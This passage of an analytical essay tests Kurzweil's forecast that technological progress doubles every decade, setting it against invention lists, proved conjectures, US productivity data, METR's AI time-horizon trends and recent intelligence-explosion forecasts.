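| US productivity rises by Philippon's constant amounts | 0.33 |
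| Rate never changes | 0.25 |

The first and fourth rows differ by a factor of ten, so even a rough count could tell them apart.

### Counting inventions since 2001

Kurzweil reads his own forecasts generously, so a count is better than an impression here. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he rated 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct. One of those 89 was that three-dimensional chips would be common, although their projected share of non-memory semiconductors by 2015 was only about 6 percent, according to a market survey. Another was that people would commonly use translation software on the phone, which he defended by pointing to apps released at the end of 2009.

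A suitable list has to judge both periods by the same standard, with no quota for either, and should have been compiled for a purpose other than this test. James Fallows (2013) published one in The Atlantic, *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel*. He asked a panel of scientists, engineers, historians of technology and others to pick and rank 25 innovations each, all made since the wheel came into wide use, and the magazine combined their rankings.

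The list has 14 entries from the nineteenth century, 16 from the twentieth and none from the twenty-first. If progress doubled every ten years, the years from 2001 to 2013 should have had about 1.4 times as many entries as the whole twentieth century.

However, late recognition could explain the empty years. The most recent entry is the personal computer, from the 1970s, so the panel also found nothing from the 1980s or 1990s. The list dates the internet to the 1960s and has no separate entries for the web, search engines or social media. A panel that dates innovations this way might count the smartphone as part of the telephone and a language model as part of the computer. Historians may need until about 2050 to judge the years since 2001 fairly. The same delay makes it hard to reject Huebner's curve, which fell to the rate of the Dark Ages in 2024.

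Mathematics has less of this problem, because a conjecture is usually famous before anyone proves it. Of the 61 proved conjectures that Kang and colleagues collected, about 33 were proved in 1960–1999 and 28 in 2000–2019. If progress doubled every ten years, the first twenty years of this century would have brought three times as many proofs as the entire twentieth century, or at least 99. To meet Kurzweil's forecast of four times the twentieth century's total by 2026, mathematicians would have had to prove more than a hundred further conjectures of similar fame since 2020. The shortfall is large, although the list is short and a proof is not a technology.

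The counts from Finnish and Swedish trade journals also avoid the delay. The Finnish count levelled off after 2000, when it should have been doubling every decade.

*Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, goes further and argues that change is probably slower now than in some earlier periods. Its best evidence comes from the early twentieth century. US motor vehicle registrations rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926, doubling about every 2.3 years, and electric utilities increased their output from 2 billion kilowatt hours in 1902 to 69 billion in 1926. But these figures show how fast inventions spread, not how fast people make new ones. ITIF also credits those decades with the sewing machine, whose main patents date from around 1850.

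The think tank's other evidence is mixed. It treats 3.8 percent annual growth in US patents between 2006 and 2015 as a sign that technology is not speeding up, but at that rate patents double every 18 or 19 years, faster than on most historical lists. The consultancy Gartner's forecast in 2000 included biometrics, quantum computing, the 3D web, micropayments and grid computing, and ITIF wrote two decades later that none was in widespread use. ITIF was wrong about biometrics, since millions of people were already unlocking their phones with a fingerprint or their face. The complaint is otherwise fair, but it shows that forecasters chose badly, and other inventions may have been the ones that mattered.

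### Kling's productivity forecast

The economist Arnold Kling turned Kurzweil's claim into a forecast of US labour productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour, which can be measured without anyone having to recognise an invention. In *Kurzweilomics*, Kling (2005) reasoned that innovation drives productivity, so if the rate of innovation doubles every decade, the growth rate of productivity should too.

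| Decade ending | Growth per year in Kling's projection | Productivity at the end (2005 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.5% | 1 |
| 2015 | 7% | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 14% | 7.3 |

An average income of $35,000 would have grown to more than $250,000 by 2025, at 2005 prices. Kling had some reason to take this forecast seriously, because productivity growth had risen from 1.6 percent a year between 1960 and 1992 to more than 3 percent in the late 1990s and 3.8 percent from 2001 to 2004. Economists expected about 2 percent for the following decades, but he thought the previous ten years' data were reasonably consistent with much faster growth.

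Growth slowed almost as soon as he wrote this. Sprague (2021), in *The U.S. productivity slowdown*, found that productivity growth had been below average since 2005, a dramatic reversal of the boom around the turn of the century. Productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown by 2.2 percent a year since, according to the latest US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures, reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In August, before a revision, BLS (2026) had put the later rate at 2.1 percent.

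If productivity grew about as fast in 2006 and 2007 as in the years that followed, its level in 2025 was about 1.4 times that of 2005, compared with the 7.3 times Kling projected. The best recent year was 2024, when productivity grew 3.2 percent after revision, according to the Polish financial daily Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the 14 percent average annual growth that Kling's projection required for a whole decade.

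Kurzweil could fairly say that this was Kling's forecast and not his. The claim that percentage growth doubles every decade is much stronger than the claim that the absolute gain does. If only the absolute gain had doubled each decade, starting from Kling's 3.5 percent for 1995 to 2005, productivity would have reached about 2.7 times its 2005 level by 2025. It actually rose by 0.4 times that level, less than a quarter of the 1.7 that even this weaker version requires.

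The era ratio is close to 1, while ten-year doubling predicts 4. If productivity grew by 1.6 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 3.5 percent a year from 1995 to 2005, the gain over those twenty years was about 0.4 on the same scale, the same as the gain from 2005 to 2025. Philippon's straight line fits much better than ten-year doubling, though it would not have predicted the boom from 1995 to 2005.

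Kurzweil made an economic forecast in an early version of his 2001 essay. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes him as writing that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, that recessions were likely to be shallow and short, and that the long-term growth rate would continue "at a double exponential rate". He left the key paragraph out of later reprints. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and 2021, and the 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic. The recession that began in 2007 was the deepest since the Great Depression.

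### Kurzweil's defence

In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes that progress has continued to accelerate "in defiance of the doubters" and that events have kept to his schedule. His evidence includes smartphones and social media, which hardly existed in 2005, and AI systems that write essays and pass bar exams. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent, or more than 30,000-fold. A dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005.

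All of this happened, but nearly all of it is information technology. In 2001 he applied the ten-year doubling to the overall rate of technical progress, whereas he now states his law for "information technologies like computing". The newer law could be true even if kitchens, bridges and aircraft barely changed.

Even computing has fallen behind Kurzweil's original timetable. In the Edge interview, he expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations a second within about twenty years, roughly his estimate for a human brain. *Halfway to the Singularity*, on the blog Letters from Prometheus, compares a similar projection for 2023 with his own later data and finds a hundredfold shortfall. A gain of 11,200-fold in about 18 years means a doubling every 16 months, and at that pace the shortfall amounts to a delay of about nine years.

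He concedes that the missing productivity is a puzzle. His answer, which FAI quotes at length, is that official statistics leave out most of the value of digital products because people get them free or very cheaply. In 1963 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid $3.1 million, or about $30 million in 2023 prices, for the computer he used as a student. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to national output.

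The price of a phone surely understates what it does for its owner. But assuming that value rises in proportion to computing power gives absurd results, because a phone 100,000 times as powerful as that machine would be worth $3 trillion, and ten of them would be worth more than the US economy produces in a year. FAI suggests a simpler explanation, that each gain in computing power is worth less to the buyer than the one before. This agrees with Thompson and colleagues' finding that steady improvements in results need exponential increases in computing.

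Kurzweil also estimates the value of social media without relying on computing power. He argues that if people spend time on social media when they could be earning money, the service must be worth at least the earnings they give up. On this basis he values social media at more than $1 trillion a year to Americans in 2019, compared with the $36 billion in advertising revenue that official figures count. FAI doubts that academic economists take the method seriously but finds the reasoning more satisfactory than the phone comparison.

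A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of US output in 2019, so if the figure is right, including it would raise growth since 2005 by perhaps a third of a percentage point a year. For Kling's projection to hold, the uncounted value would have to be about four times as large as the whole measured economy, or about as large as the measured economy for the milder version, in which absolute gains double each decade.

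Radio and television were also free to anyone with a set, and Americans adopted them quickly. The share of households with a radio rose from 10 to 68 percent in the decade after 1925, according to ITIF. Counting leisure this way would therefore add a good deal to the twentieth century as well, and only the difference between the two periods would support Kurzweil's forecast. Nobody knows exactly how large that difference is. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators for signs of explosive growth, does not yet include a regularly updated estimate of gains outside the official accounts, though the lab plans to add one.

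He has kept to his position in 2026 but has not quantified the progress made since 2001. In March, the Russian state news agency РИА Новости quoted him in translation in *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) as saying that when something grows exponentially, progress seems to begin suddenly. In November, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that AI is a way for people to expand who they are and that it "will expand exponentially".

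### What recent AI adds

The remark about sudden beginnings is Kurzweil's best reply, because AI has improved very fast in the last few years. He deserves credit for expecting this. When he predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, most experts at a Stanford conference thought it would take a hundred years, as he recalls in the РИА Новости article. In the Edge interview he predicted that machines would match human intelligence within thirty years. With five years left, that looks far more reasonable than it did to his critics.

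The best measure of the speed comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

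At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold a year. The percentage growth rate has also risen, since METR's estimate of the doubling time in March 2025 was about seven months. Kurzweil's double exponential requires such a rise, and the computing record since 2001 does not show one. But the METR series covers only a few years of one technology, and mostly one kind of work. Completing tasks ten times as long is also not obviously ten times as much technological change, which is the old difficulty with measuring change by absolute gains in performance.

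The most striking single achievement is in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, and a computer has checked every step. The hypothesis would be only one entry on a list of conjectures, though it is hard to think of one that deserves more weight. Kurzweil's forecast would hold for mathematics, or at least for the part of the record that begins in 1960, if more than a hundred famous conjectures, counted by the same rule as before, had been settled since 2020.

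The economy has changed much less so far. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 percent, and he calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The official figures are consistent with this. Productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous cycle, but that period begins three years before most people had used a chatbot. In the third quarter of 2026 productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent, but its growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent.

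A major technology can produce only weak productivity gains. Firms take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing to output, however important it was to mathematics. With a lag of a few years, productivity figures could still miss most of what AI has done since 2023, but they would already reflect most of the change forecast for the years before 2015 if it had happened.

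With smooth ten-year doubling, the first ten years after March 2001 should have brought as much change as the whole twentieth century, and the first twenty years three times as much. About 64 percent of the forecast change should have arrived by March 2021. As Kurzweil says, exponential growth can surprise people who expect a straight line, but at this rate nearly all of the change can't come in the last five years.

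A burst at the end would have had to be very large to make up the difference. Suppose that progress grew by 1.05 percent a year until 2021, as the slow-growth view holds. The twentieth century then amounts to about 62 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The forecast requires four times that, or 248 years, and the first twenty years of the new century supply only 22. The remaining 226 would have had to arrive between 2021 and 2026, at about 45 years of progress every year. AI research may have felt that fast to some of the people doing it, but medicine, transport and construction did not move at anything like that pace.

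The shortfall before 2021 is even larger if doubling times shrank after 2001, as Kurzweil expected. If the rate of progress had doubled steadily every ten years from 2001, the two decades to 2021 would have brought 43 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Shorter doubling times should have brought even more.

A late steepening supports a different claim, that progress can be modest for decades and then become much faster when a new kind of tool arrives. Philippon's productivity series has breaks of this sort, after which the yearly gain was three or four times as large. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Kling quotes, describes a far more dramatic shift, in which the economy might within about a century start doubling every two weeks or less. Kurzweil's mechanism, in which better tools make the next tools sooner, could well drive such a shift, but the shift would not depend on his ten-year doubling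 time.

Quarterly data can also help show whether AI has started to speed up growth in the whole economy. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020 and calculated the range in which 99 percent of quarters through 2027 should fall if nothing has changed. A quarter of 10 percent annualised growth would be well outside that range, but a quarter of 5 percent would not. According to the same article, Elon Musk had forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. In the third quarter of 2026, output in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annualised 3.7 percent.

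### A century's progress in a decade

The most ambitious recent forecast is also based on AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing hundreds of times as fast as human research effort. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

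If a century's worth means 100 years of progress at today's rate, and growth starts from that rate, the doubling time T has to satisfy

(T / ln 2) × (2^(10/T) − 1) = 100

which gives about 1.9 years. By the end of the decade, progress would be running at 37 times today's rate. A different reading changes the answer only a little. On the slow-growth trend, the century up to 2025 amounts to about 62 years at today's rate, and fitting those into ten years takes a doubling every 2.3 years. Kurzweil's own recent statement, that the next ten years will bring 175 years of progress, needs a doubling every 1.6 years.

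If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, as the 2001 forecast assumed, a century's worth of progress at today's rate would take 30 years. The new forecasts are for much faster progress, and they don't depend on the old one being right. Even if progress has been slow, steady or declining until now, its rate could double every two years from here if AI can do most of the work of research. The forecast for 2001 to 2026 would still have been wrong.

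More thinking may not be enough. Sustaining Moore's law has taken ever more researchers, so research effort may have to grow far faster than progress does. AI could perhaps supply that effort, but drugs would still have to go through trials in people, and engineers would still have to build a reactor to learn what is wrong with it. If these steps take as long as they do today, they would hold back medicine and energy much more than software or mathematics, where AI can check much of its own work.

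The early years of a decade that brought 100 years of progress would be a poor guide to the outcome. With a doubling every 1.9 years, the first five years would bring only about 14 of those 100 years of progress, the same amount that a doubling every ten years would bring over the whole decade.
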